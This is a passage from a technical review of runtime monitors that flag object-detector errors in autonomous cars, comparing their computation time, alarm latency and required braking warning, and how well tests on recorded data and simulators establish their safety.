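| Antonante and colleagues (factor graph) | 0.79 ms | Locating faults from the test results | Intel i9-9820X and two RTX 2080 Ti, for Apollo |
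| Chen and colleagues | 39 to 72 ms on average, 155 ms at worst | All checks on one frame, in Python | Intel i7-7700 |
| Hekmatnejad and colleagues (STPL) | 8 ms to 63.5 s | One rule, 200 recorded frames | Intel i7-8550U laptop |

The times cover different amounts of work, so they can't be used to rank the monitors. TRIM's 0.159 milliseconds excludes copying the signals from the detector and summarising them, which takes up to another millisecond on a fast graphics card (an RTX 5090). TRIM is still fast with that time included. Antonante and colleagues' slowest method, a deep neural network, takes about 25 milliseconds.

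Only the KITTI monitor of Chen and colleagues comes close to the limit for a live system. Its average processing time is below the 100 milliseconds between frames in all five recordings, but in four of them at least one frame took longer. The slow part is the tracker, which compares image patches. Chen and colleagues suggest using a simpler tracker, or a time-out after which the monitor moves to the next frame. Frames with many objects probably take longest, so a time-out would probably make the monitor skip frames from crowded scenes, where the detector has the most objects to miss.

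Published speeds can also depend on a favourable choice of detector. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* gives 41 frames per second for 3D-TC2, the check for planted ghost objects. The detector and a motion-prediction network run in parallel, and the comparison follows. With the detector PointPillars, the total is

max(16, 19) + 5 = 24 ms

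With SECOND, the study's other detector, the first number rises from 16 to 50 milliseconds and the total rises to 55 milliseconds, or 18 frames per second. That is slightly too slow to keep up with the 20 LiDAR scans per second in nuScenes. The times for the networks come from the papers that introduced them, so nobody measured the 41 frames per second on one machine.

### Why crowded scenes take longer

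A rule about several objects at once has to consider every way of choosing them. With n objects in a frame and k nested object variables in the formula, the monitor checks up to

nᵏ

combinations. Take a rule that when a car disappears, some other object must be in a position to hide it. The rule needs one variable for the car, one for the search for the same car in the next frame, and one for the object that might hide it. With 20 objects per frame, that makes up to 20³ = 8,000 combinations.

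Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested this growth by altering Berkeley DeepDrive data to contain set numbers of objects. They ran a rule with three nested variables on 25 frames.

| Objects per frame | Combinations, at most | Time for 25 frames | Increase over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 | 0.06 s | – |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.44 s | 7.4 times |
| 20 | 8,000 | 2.42 s | 5.5 times |
| 40 | 64,000 | 20.03 s | 8.3 times |

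Doubling the number of objects should multiply the running time by 2³ = 8, and the measured increase is fairly close to that. At 10 Hz, 25 frames last 2.5 seconds, so the tool would barely keep up with 20 objects and would take eight times too long with 40.

A program can often avoid reaching this bound. In the rule about the hidden car, the second variable must have the same identity number as the first, so the program could look that number up directly instead of trying all 20 objects. This would leave 400 combinations. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also suggest evaluating combinations in parallel.

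PerceMon's running time grows less regularly. Its two test rules each use two object variables, so going from five objects to ten should take about four times as long. It took 39 times as long for the rule on consistent detections and 27 times as long for the rule on smooth trajectories. Balakrishnan and colleagues do not explain the jump, and they tested at most ten objects on average. If the time kept growing by a factor of 39 with each doubling, the first rule would take about 21 milliseconds with 20 objects and 0.8 seconds with 40. If it grew by a factor of four, 40 objects would take only 9 milliseconds. The difference matters because a busy junction can easily have 20 road users.

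### Long recordings and short windows

The 63.5 seconds for 200 frames looks disqualifying, since 200 frames at 10 Hz last only 20 seconds. But it comes from an offline tool, which receives the whole recording at once, and from a rule without a time limit. For each frame in which the rule picks an object, the tool examines every later frame, which makes

200 × 201 / 2 = 20,100

pairs of frames. Doubling the recording should therefore roughly quadruple the time, and it did: the same rule took 16.3 seconds for 100 frames. If the rule covered only the next five frames, there would be about 1,200 pairs. Hekmatnejad and colleagues conclude that live monitoring is practical for rules with short time limits, which seems right as long as the rule has few object variables.

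Running time depends as much on the type of rule as on the length of the recording. On the same 200 frames, a rule with one object variable, no stored time and no operations on boxes took 8 milliseconds. A rule with two variables and a stored time took 11.3 seconds, and the slowest rule, with two variables and many operations on boxes, took 63.5 seconds.

*Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (2024) presents STREM, a tool that searches for patterns of frames much as a text editor searches for patterns of letters. For queries without operations on boxes, the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of objects. The tradeoff is that a query cannot follow one particular object from frame to frame, so STREM could not replace the rules against class flips. In live use, it searches backwards from each new frame. A query without a length limit could search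 back to the start of the drive, so the tool's designers advise setting a fixed maximum.

### Waiting for the frames a rule needs

Suppose a rule requires that an object the detector has lost must reappear within the next five frames. If a car vanishes, the monitor cannot know that the rule is broken until the fifth of those frames has arrived. At 10 Hz the wait is

5 / 10 = 0.5 s

however fast the code is. If computing the verdict takes 0.6 milliseconds, the alarm comes after 500.6 milliseconds, and code that ran a thousand times faster would save almost nothing. At the Tempe car's 44 miles per hour, the vehicle covers nearly 10 metres in that half second. At the 2 Hz of nuScenes labels, the same rule would wait 2.5 seconds.

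A monitor can detect violations of some rules about later frames without waiting this long. The strict KITTI rule requires a cyclist to remain a cyclist for five more frames, so a monitor could raise an alarm at the first frame with the wrong class. It needs all five frames only to confirm that the rule holds. PerceMon, as Balakrishnan and colleagues describe it, collects the future frames that a formula refers to before it evaluates the formula, so it would apparently wait half a second in both cases.

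Making a rule more tolerant reduces false alarms from single bad frames but delays the alarm. If the detector has to give the right class in at least four frames out of five, the alarm can come no earlier than the second misclassified frame. At 10 Hz, that is at least 0.1 seconds after the first.

Rules that use only past data can also be late. PerceMon's rule for consistent detections raises its alarm only when a vanished car returns, so a gap of eight frames delays the alarm by about 0.8 seconds. One of STREM's example queries reports a cyclist who has been within a metre of the car's front left side for 300 frames, which takes five seconds in the 60 Hz simulation. This query detects a traffic situation rather than a detector error, but an error rule that requires 300 frames of evidence would be just as slow.

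The time between tests also delays detection. In the Apollo experiment by Antonante and colleagues, tests were 0.3 seconds apart, so an error that begins at a random moment goes untested for 0.15 seconds on average, about 190 times as long as the factor graph takes to compute. TRIM, as tested on nuScenes, produces a new result only every half second.

### How much warning a car needs

A car driving at speed v that brakes with deceleration a stops within v²/2a. If it would otherwise hit a stationary obstacle in T seconds, the obstacle is vT away, so braking prevents the collision when

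T ≥ v / 2a

Any delay between the alarm and the brakes adds to the minimum warning time. At the Tempe car's speed and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, that minimum is 1.6 seconds, but only 1.2 seconds remained when Uber's software registered the emergency.

Antonante and colleagues report warning times only for the scene with the crossing deer. The first alarm came 7.19 seconds before the collision, when the car was travelling at about 8.4 metres per second, or 30 km/h. They compare this with the 1.4 seconds the car would need to stop. By the formula above, even 0.7 seconds of warning would have been enough. In ten runs at different times of day and in different weather, the alarm came 7.54 seconds before the collision on average, with no false alarms.

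This is a comfortable margin, partly because the car was slow. If it drove at constant speed, it was about 61 metres from the point of collision at the first alarm. A car braking equally hard could stop within that distance from up to 97 km/h, if the radar detected the deer at the same distance. The margin also depends on the deer being in view for several seconds and the radar detecting it early. The Apollo scenario with the hidden pedestrian would be a harder test, but Antonante and colleagues give no warning time for it.

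A car that gets an early alarm also needs a rule for when to act. Braking fully at the first alarm would have stopped the car about 55 metres short of the deer. In *Perception Simplex*, the car intervenes only if the missed obstacle could cause a collision within the time the car needs to stop. The system uses the obstacle's position, speed and greatest possible acceleration to estimate where the obstacle could be by then.

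We can also count the available time in frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* considers a stopped car ahead and a tracker that drops an object after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames. Five more misses then lead to a crash. A monitor that checks the detector's raw output has all 14 frames to detect the problem, but one that checks only the tracker's list of objects has just the last five. If this second monitor needs five frames to flag an error, no time is left to brake.

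A direct test is to make the car brake at the alarm and see whether it still crashes. *Dual Stress* (2026) did this for a monitor that watches a motion planner, not a detector. Full braking from the moment of the alarm prevented 82 of 85 simulated collisions, so nearly all the alarms came early enough. The researchers had not yet tested equally hard braking at moments without an alarm, so the result does not show how much the timing of the alarms contributed.

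### Predicting a miss before it happens

A monitor could gain time by warning of errors before they occur. Yatbaz and colleagues trained versions of TRIM to predict whether CenterPoint would miss an object in a later frame. They used signals from three layers of the detector instead of the two that gave the best result for the current frame.

| Time ahead | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |
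|---|---|---|
| Current frame | 0.692 | 82.7% |
| 0.5 s | 0.697 | 79.9% |
| 1.0 s | 0.690 | 80.3% |
| 1.5 s | 0.687 | 82.2% |
| 2.5 s | 0.668 | 87.1% |

Predicting misses half a second ahead appears to be no harder than recognising current ones, probably because many errors persist across frames. Suppose the detector misses a half-hidden cyclist for three seconds, which is six labelled frames on nuScenes. For five of those frames, the error has already begun when the monitor makes its prediction half a second earlier. A monitor that only recognised current errors would be scored as predicting those five misses, even though it gave no warning before the error began.

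Yatbaz and colleagues acknowledge that persistent errors may contribute to the result, and that the result does not measure how early the monitor warns before an error starts. Scoring only the frames before the detector's first miss would separate the prediction of new errors from the persistence of old ones. Even without that correction, the false-alarm rates are too high to use the predictions to trigger braking.

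### From the start of an error to the alarm

None of the studies of PerceMon, STPL, 3D-TC2, the KITTI monitor or Apollo reports an average delay from the start of an error to the alarm. The first four give only computation times. The Apollo study also gives the time between the alarm and the collision, but not how long the camera detector had been missing the deer before the alarm. The closest figure is a single example from Huang and colleagues' work on pedestrian videos, where the method flagged an identity switch 13 frames after it happened, which would be 1.3 seconds at 10 Hz.

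An average delay could still mislead, because it leaves out errors that the monitor never flags. A fairer measure is the share of all errors that the monitor flags within set times, such as 0.1, 0.5 and 1 second. KITTI and Waymo Open have frequent enough labels to measure this for natural errors, but nuScenes labels are too infrequent for the shorter limits.

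## What can a test on recorded data not establish?

Even if a monitor flags every missed pedestrian on KITTI within 0.1 seconds, the test doesn't show that it would prevent a crash, because the recording continues in the same way whatever the monitor does. Recordings also contain few dangerous moments, and most scores weight harmless and dangerous errors equally.

### An alarm changes nothing in a recording

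A recorded car doesn't respond to a monitor's alarms, so a test on recorded data can't show what braking at those alarms would have prevented or caused. If the human driver brakes for a pedestrian whom the detector misses, the recorded car stops in time with or without an alarm. An experimenter can count the alarm as correct, but can't tell whether the software would have hit the pedestrian or whether braking at the alarm would have been early enough. If the monitor raises a false alarm on a motorway, the recorded car doesn't brake, so the experimenter can't tell whether the lorry behind would have hit it.

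Braking would also change the sensor data that follow. The sensors would record the same objects from different distances and at different times, so the detector would make different errors, which may set off new alarms. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists accumulating errors, interaction with other road users and recovery as things that tests on recorded data can't measure.

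Several studies have measured how well driving software's scores on recorded data predict its driving in a simulator. They did not test monitors, so they bear on monitors only by analogy. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer from camera images in CARLA. The networks' average squared steering error on recorded data correlated at only 0.39 with the share of trips they completed. Two networks had similar average errors, yet one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The one that crashed had made a large steering mistake during a turn, too brief to affect its average much. Monitor recall is also an average, so a monitor can catch 95% of faulty frames and still miss the two seconds of faults that lead to a crash.

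The correlation rose to 0.77 when Codevilla and colleagues added recordings from two cameras, one pointed 30 degrees to the left and the other 30 degrees to the right. These images resemble what a car would see after drifting off course, a view that recordings of good driving almost never contain.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison with 82 variants of a newer network on longer, busier routes. It used CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions. One of the better steering scores from 2018 had a correlation of 0.65 at the time but only 0.22 in this comparison. The paper's own score, which gives more weight to errors in frames where the network is uncertain, reached 0.69.

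Newer scores on recorded data predict driving in simulation better overall, but their collision component does not. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for planners on NAVSIM and in CARLA. NAVSIM scores a four-second planned path against recorded traffic on several measures, including collisions and progress. Its total score ranked eight planners in nearly the same order as CARLA did, but its collision score had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with driving in CARLA. That figure is a rough estimate, because it comes from only eight planners, whose collision scores all lie between 97.8 and 99.5. SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision score, fell from third place on NAVSIM to fifth in CARLA because CARLA penalises driving too slowly. Similarly, a monitor that brakes at the slightest doubt could have excellent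 recall on recorded data but produce a car that hardly moves.

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz et al., 2023) provides the strongest evidence in favor of testing on recorded data. The study ran each of 16 LiDAR detectors in the same driving software on 36 routes in CARLA. The detectors' average precision had a correlation of 0.80 with the driving score and 0.90 with the number of collisions. Computing the detection scores takes about four minutes per detector, while the drives take three days.

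| Study | Score on recorded data | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | Squared steering error, one camera | Trips completed | 0.39 |
| Codevilla and colleagues | Squared steering error, three cameras | Trips completed | 0.77 |
| Aich and colleagues | Uncertainty-weighted error | Driving score | 0.69 |
| Wang and colleagues | Distance from the human driver's path | Driving score | 0.14 |
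| Wang and colleagues | NAVSIM total | Driving score | 0.90 |
| Schreier and colleagues | Detector's average precision | Driving score | 0.80 |
| Schreier and colleagues | Detector's average precision | Collisions | 0.90 |

The table leaves out minus signs. Wang and colleagues report 0.36 for the distance from the human driver's path, but the seven pairs of values in their table give 0.14.

The high correlations for detectors are based on only 16 detectors, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.52 to 0.93. More importantly, Schreier and colleagues scored each detector on the CARLA drives in which it was used. If a poor detector led the car into confusing situations, its score reflected them. A fixed recording such as nuScenes doesn't include situations caused by the tested detector's errors, so scores from it might predict driving performance less well.

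A detector's accuracy also affects driving more directly than a monitor's recall does. More accurate boxes help the planner in every frame, while an alarm helps only if the car responds to it correctly. Ranking monitors by recall may still predict which one prevents the most crashes, but the studies in the table did not test this.

### A missed parked car counts as much as a missed pedestrian

Most recall figures count a missed car parked behind the vehicle the same as a missed pedestrian ahead. A monitor could therefore catch 90% of errors and still miss the ones that matter. TRIM's 50-metre corridor excludes some irrelevant objects but may still include a car parked safely at the kerb.

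Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, measured how often better detection changes a braking decision. They ran the detector YOLOv8s on nuScenes images at low and high resolution and passed each output to a simple braking controller. The controller considers objects in a corridor 2.4 metres wide and works out how hard the car must brake to stop 2 metres behind the most urgent one. At speed v, with a stationary object d metres ahead, the required deceleration is

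v² / 2(d − 2)

At 10 metres per second, the braking command for an object 22 metres away is 2.5 metres per second squared. The researchers then scored each braking command against the one computed from the labelled objects.

Switching to high resolution changed this score in only 273 of 3,376 frames (8%). Across all the datasets and controllers tested, between 34% and 62% of the changes that had any effect made the decision worse. In one frame, the high-resolution detector found a bus that the other had missed. The bus was outside the car's path, but the position estimated from the image was inside it, so the controller braked hard unnecessarily. A monitor that flagged the missed bus would have been correct, but missing the bus was harmless, and detecting it led to the unnecessary braking.

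Planner-based scoring tries to measure relevance directly. The experimenter runs a planner twice, once with the labelled objects and once with the detected ones, and compares the results. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) uses a planner that gives a probability for each position the car might take next. If p is the probability with labelled objects and q the probability with detected ones, the difference between the two is

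D = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x)/q(x))

where x runs over the possible positions. Suppose that the planner would stop before a crossing with probability 0.9 if it had the labels, but only 0.1 with the detector's output, which lacks a pedestrian. With just these two outcomes, stopping and driving on, the difference is

0.9 · ln 9 + 0.1 · ln(1/9) = 1.76

If the detector instead misses a parked car behind the vehicle, both probabilities stay at 0.9 and the difference is zero. People without expert knowledge agreed significantly more often with the planner-based score than with standard detection scores.

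Planner-based scores depend on the planner, however, so *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) advises comparing them only when they come from the same planner. Schreier and colleagues also found that the planner-based scores they tried predicted driving less well than average precision did. Their correlations were at most 0.78 with the driving score and 0.77 with collisions. A simpler change, giving nearby objects more weight, raised the correlation between average precision and collisions from 0.90 to 0.955, although it lowered the correlation with the driving score. Experimenters could weight a monitor's missed errors by distance in the same way, with very little extra work.

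### An alarm only for dangerous errors

Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, use relevance to decide when to raise an alarm. Their method starts after a perception monitor has found an error. It compares the scene as the car perceives it with an alternative scene in which the error is corrected. For each scene, prediction software generates 1,000 possible futures and gives each one a cost, which is higher when the situation is more dangerous. If A is the cost in the perceived scene and B the cost in the alternative, the risk is

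R = Pr(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

The limit θ is the cost that a chosen share p of the perceived futures does not exceed. R is the chance that the corrected scene is more dangerous than this limit. Missing a parked car behind the vehicle hardly changes the costs, so R stays low. The method raises an alarm only when it is 90% confident that R is above 0.9.

The researchers built 100 scenarios in the nuPlan simulator, each 20 seconds long and with at least one inserted perception error. The car had a collision in 24 of them. The counts below are calculated from the researchers' published rates.

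| Method | Collisions flagged, of 24 | False alarms, of 76 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at every perception error | 24 | 76 | 24% |
| Assume that the car and other road users seek a collision | 23 | 71 | 24% |
| Compare collision probabilities | 22 | 57 | 28% |
| Task-aware risk | 22 | 5 | 81% |

The task-aware method removed 71 of the 76 false alarms and missed two collisions. Its alarms came 4.7 seconds before the collision on average, with a median of 3.0 seconds.

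This is the strongest evidence so far that a relevance filter could make alarms usable, but the test favoured the filter. Antonante and colleagues made the alternative scene by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres to the correct positions, so they assumed that a monitor had already identified the error almost perfectly. They also tried three values of p and two cost functions on the same 100 scenarios and highlighted the best combination. The simulated car could move freely but never acted on an alarm, so the test doesn't show how many of the 22 flagged collisions would have been prevented.

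The best result also doesn't fit the printed method. To allow for sampling error, the method widens each percentile by

√(ln(2/α) / 2n) = 0.039

for n = 1,000 futures and α = 0.1. At the best setting, p = 0.99, it would therefore need the 102.9th percentile, which doesn't exist. By the printed definitions, the lower bound on R would then always be zero and the method could never raise an alarm. The software presumably uses the largest sampled cost instead. That may work well, but the published confidence guarantee doesn't cover it.

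### Five and a half hours of driving

The 1,000 scenes of nuScenes add up to about 5.6 hours. Suppose a car with a monitor gets through all of them without a single dangerous failure that the monitor misses. If such failures occur independently at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

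For 5.6 hours of data, that is 0.54 failures per hour. So even with a perfect result on the whole dataset, dangerous failures could still occur about once every two hours.

| Driving without a failure | Hours | 95% upper bound per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 nuScenes test scenes | 0.83 | 3.6 |
| KITTI | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| All of nuScenes | 5.6 | 0.54 |
| Waymo Open, first release | 6.4 | 0.47 |
| 5,400 times nuScenes | 30,000 | 0.0001 |

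The last row corresponds to a target of one failure in 10,000 hours. This target is invented for illustration and is not strict, since a taxi driving eight hours a day would reach 10,000 hours in under three and a half years.

These bounds are also too optimistic, because they assume that the hours are independent. Many errors persist across frames, so the second of two successive frames adds little information. Statisticians estimate the loss by dividing the number of frames by

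1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of frames per scene and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same scene. TRIM's 6,019 test frames come from 150 scenes, about 40 in each. If ρ were 0.5 (an invented value), they would carry as much information as 294 independent frames.

Frames from the same scene may not be independent, so Pham Cong and Luong resample whole scenes rather than single frames when they compute confidence intervals. Scenes from the same drive may not be independent either, because they share the same weather and streets, so in their nuPlan tests the researchers resample whole recordings.

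Recall is much cheaper to establish than a failure rate, because it requires errors and not hours. If a monitor catches all of n independent errors, the 95% lower bound on its recall is

0.05^(1/n)

If a monitor catches three out of three errors, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its recall is above 37%. Catching 299 out of 299 would raise that bound to 99%. Experimenters can deliberately collect dangerous errors from simulators, test tracks or large archives. Such a collection would support a claim about recall on that kind of error, but not about how often the error occurs on the road. Hourly rates from nuScenes have the same limitation, because its creators picked the scenes by hand.

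### Other cities, sensors and detectors

A monitor's rates can change even if nobody changes the monitor. A LiDAR with fewer beams puts fewer points on a pedestrian, so detections flicker more often. On streets with many parked vans, more pedestrians appear suddenly, which causes more false alarms from checks that compare detections over time. A better detector can lower the monitor's precision because it makes fewer errors for the monitor to catch.

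The rate at which a monitor flags errors can differ even within one city. When Ramanagopal and colleagues ran their temporal check on recordings from Oxford, it flagged about twice as many errors per frame at several junctions as at others that looked similar. It also flagged 8% more errors under overcast skies than in sunshine, on about the same number of images. The recordings have no labels, so either the detector or the monitor may have caused these differences.

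Many tests avoid the problem by staying within one dataset. *LFA*, for example, trains the detector and the monitor on a driving dataset and tests them on other images from the same dataset. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) uses a stricter design with three datasets. It trains a detector on either KITTI or Berkeley DeepDrive, trains an activation-based monitor on a second dataset and tests both on a third. Waymo Open is the second or third dataset.

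The detectors were clearly less accurate on the new datasets. Faster R-CNN, trained on KITTI, had a mean average precision of 66.0 on KITTI, 44.8 on Berkeley DeepDrive and 44.0 on Waymo Open. The new streets and cameras may not explain the whole drop. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) points out that such comparisons mix real changes in appearance with differences in how the datasets define their labels.

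The monitor had to flag when the detector's mean average precision over ten successive frames fell below 40. Its AUROC on the third dataset was 0.86 to 0.93 across eight combinations of datasets and detectors. A simpler network that used only the detector's last layer reached 0.56 to 0.75, and one that used the confidence, size and overlap of the boxes reached 0.53 to 0.65.

So an activation-based monitor can work on a dataset that neither it nor its detector was trained on. But the task was easier than TRIM's, because ten frames of generally poor detection leave more traces than one missed pedestrian. Rahman and colleagues give no result for a monitor trained and tested on the same dataset, so it is unknown how much the change of dataset reduced performance. Their figures also need some caution, because for one combination they report 95.3% recall at a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10.9% false-alarm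 rate at 95% recall, which can't both be true of the same curve.

Rahman and colleagues modelled their box features on those of Ramanagopal's system but left out its tracker, which finds the gaps. The weak result for these features therefore doesn't show that consistency checks transfer badly.

Even a test on several datasets does not establish which roads it covers. Cheng and colleagues note that engineers often define a system's intended operating conditions only implicitly, through the data they happened to collect. Without an explicit definition, nobody can say whether a snowy street in another country is inside the tested range.

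### What a simulator repairs and what it adds

CARLA and similar simulators solve several of these problems. They supply exact labels, and they let an experimenter repeat a dangerous scene, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, many times without risk. Most importantly, the simulated car can brake when the monitor raises an alarm, and the experimenter can rerun the scene without the monitor to see what difference it made.

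In a simulator, the sensor data come from a graphics engine, and the traffic follows a script or a simple model. In the nuPlan test of task-aware risk, other vehicles adjusted their speed to the traffic, but pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. *DriveE2E* (2025) combines simulated sensor data with recorded traffic, and none of its other road users react. If the car brakes at a false alarm, a recorded vehicle behind it will drive on, so the test may count a collision that an attentive driver would have avoided. Reactive traffic can hide collisions that would happen with real drivers if every simulated driver brakes perfectly.

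The CARLA simulator also doesn't reproduce potholes or brick paving, so Aich and colleagues repeated part of their study with small remote-controlled vehicles. The uncertainty-weighted score again predicted the driving score well, but a plain average of the errors predicted it better on the longer outdoor routes.

Tests that allow a comparison give conflicting results on whether monitors perform better on simulated or real data. Ramanagopal and colleagues trained both their monitors and their detectors only on video-game images. The table compares the results of their stereo check on game footage and on KITTI, scored the same way as their check over time.

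| Detector | Game, every disagreement flagged | KITTI, every disagreement flagged | Game, with classifier | KITTI, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| RRC | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

Only one of the six scores is lower on real images. The check over time did better on KITTI in every case. The researchers think this is probably because their game footage contains many small or largely hidden cars, which KITTI's scoring ignores. The choice of scenes may therefore matter more here than the quality of the graphics.

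Training PercepGuard in CARLA instead of on real data more than tripled its false-alarm rate on real videos. A simulator result can be too pessimistic or too optimistic, and an experimenter can't correct for this without some real data.

### A test design that would close most of the gaps

Replay is still the right way to find out which errors a detector makes on real sensor data, what share of them the monitor flags, how long each alarm takes, and which of two monitors does better on identical input. It can also rule out a monitor without a simulator test. For example, a monitor that flags a quarter of the clean frames on nuScenes should not control the brakes.

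*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends backing any claim about driving software with at least one test on real recordings and one in a simulator with reactive traffic. For a monitor, experimenters would start with the recordings. They would fix the detector, the monitor and all thresholds, then run them on densely labelled data from another city and another set of sensors. They would count each uninterrupted error once and record the delay before the alarm. They would report recall separately for errors that change the braking decision, and compute confidence intervals by resampling whole drives.

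The recordings also show when the detector loses objects, at what distance and for how long. In the second step, the experimenters would reproduce these patterns in a simulator, which makes the inserted errors more like natural ones. They would run every scene three times:

- without the monitor
- with the monitor in control of the brakes
- with the same amount of braking at random moments

The random braking is necessary because a car that slows down often will have fewer collisions even if its alarms are worthless. The score would include collisions from behind and the distance the car fails to cover.

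Such a test needs more runs than most have had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the collision rate from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. For a drop from 15% to 7.5%, the size of the effect in the 2022 CARLA test of Guerin and colleagues, that is about 275 runs per version. Their test had 53. Using identical scenes for all three versions would reduce the number somewhat.

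In the last step, the monitor would run in cars with human drivers and record its alarms without acting on them. Staff would inspect the alarms and a random sample of the frames that raised no alarm. This would give a false-alarm rate for ordinary roads and a rough estimate of recall. A few braking tests with dummy pedestrians on a closed track would show whether the simulator's stopping distances are right.

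Rare failures would remain the hardest to rule out. A fleet of 100 cars driving eight hours a day would need about 38 days to collect the 30,000 failure-free hours in the earlier example. It would have to start again after any software update that changes the detector's errors.
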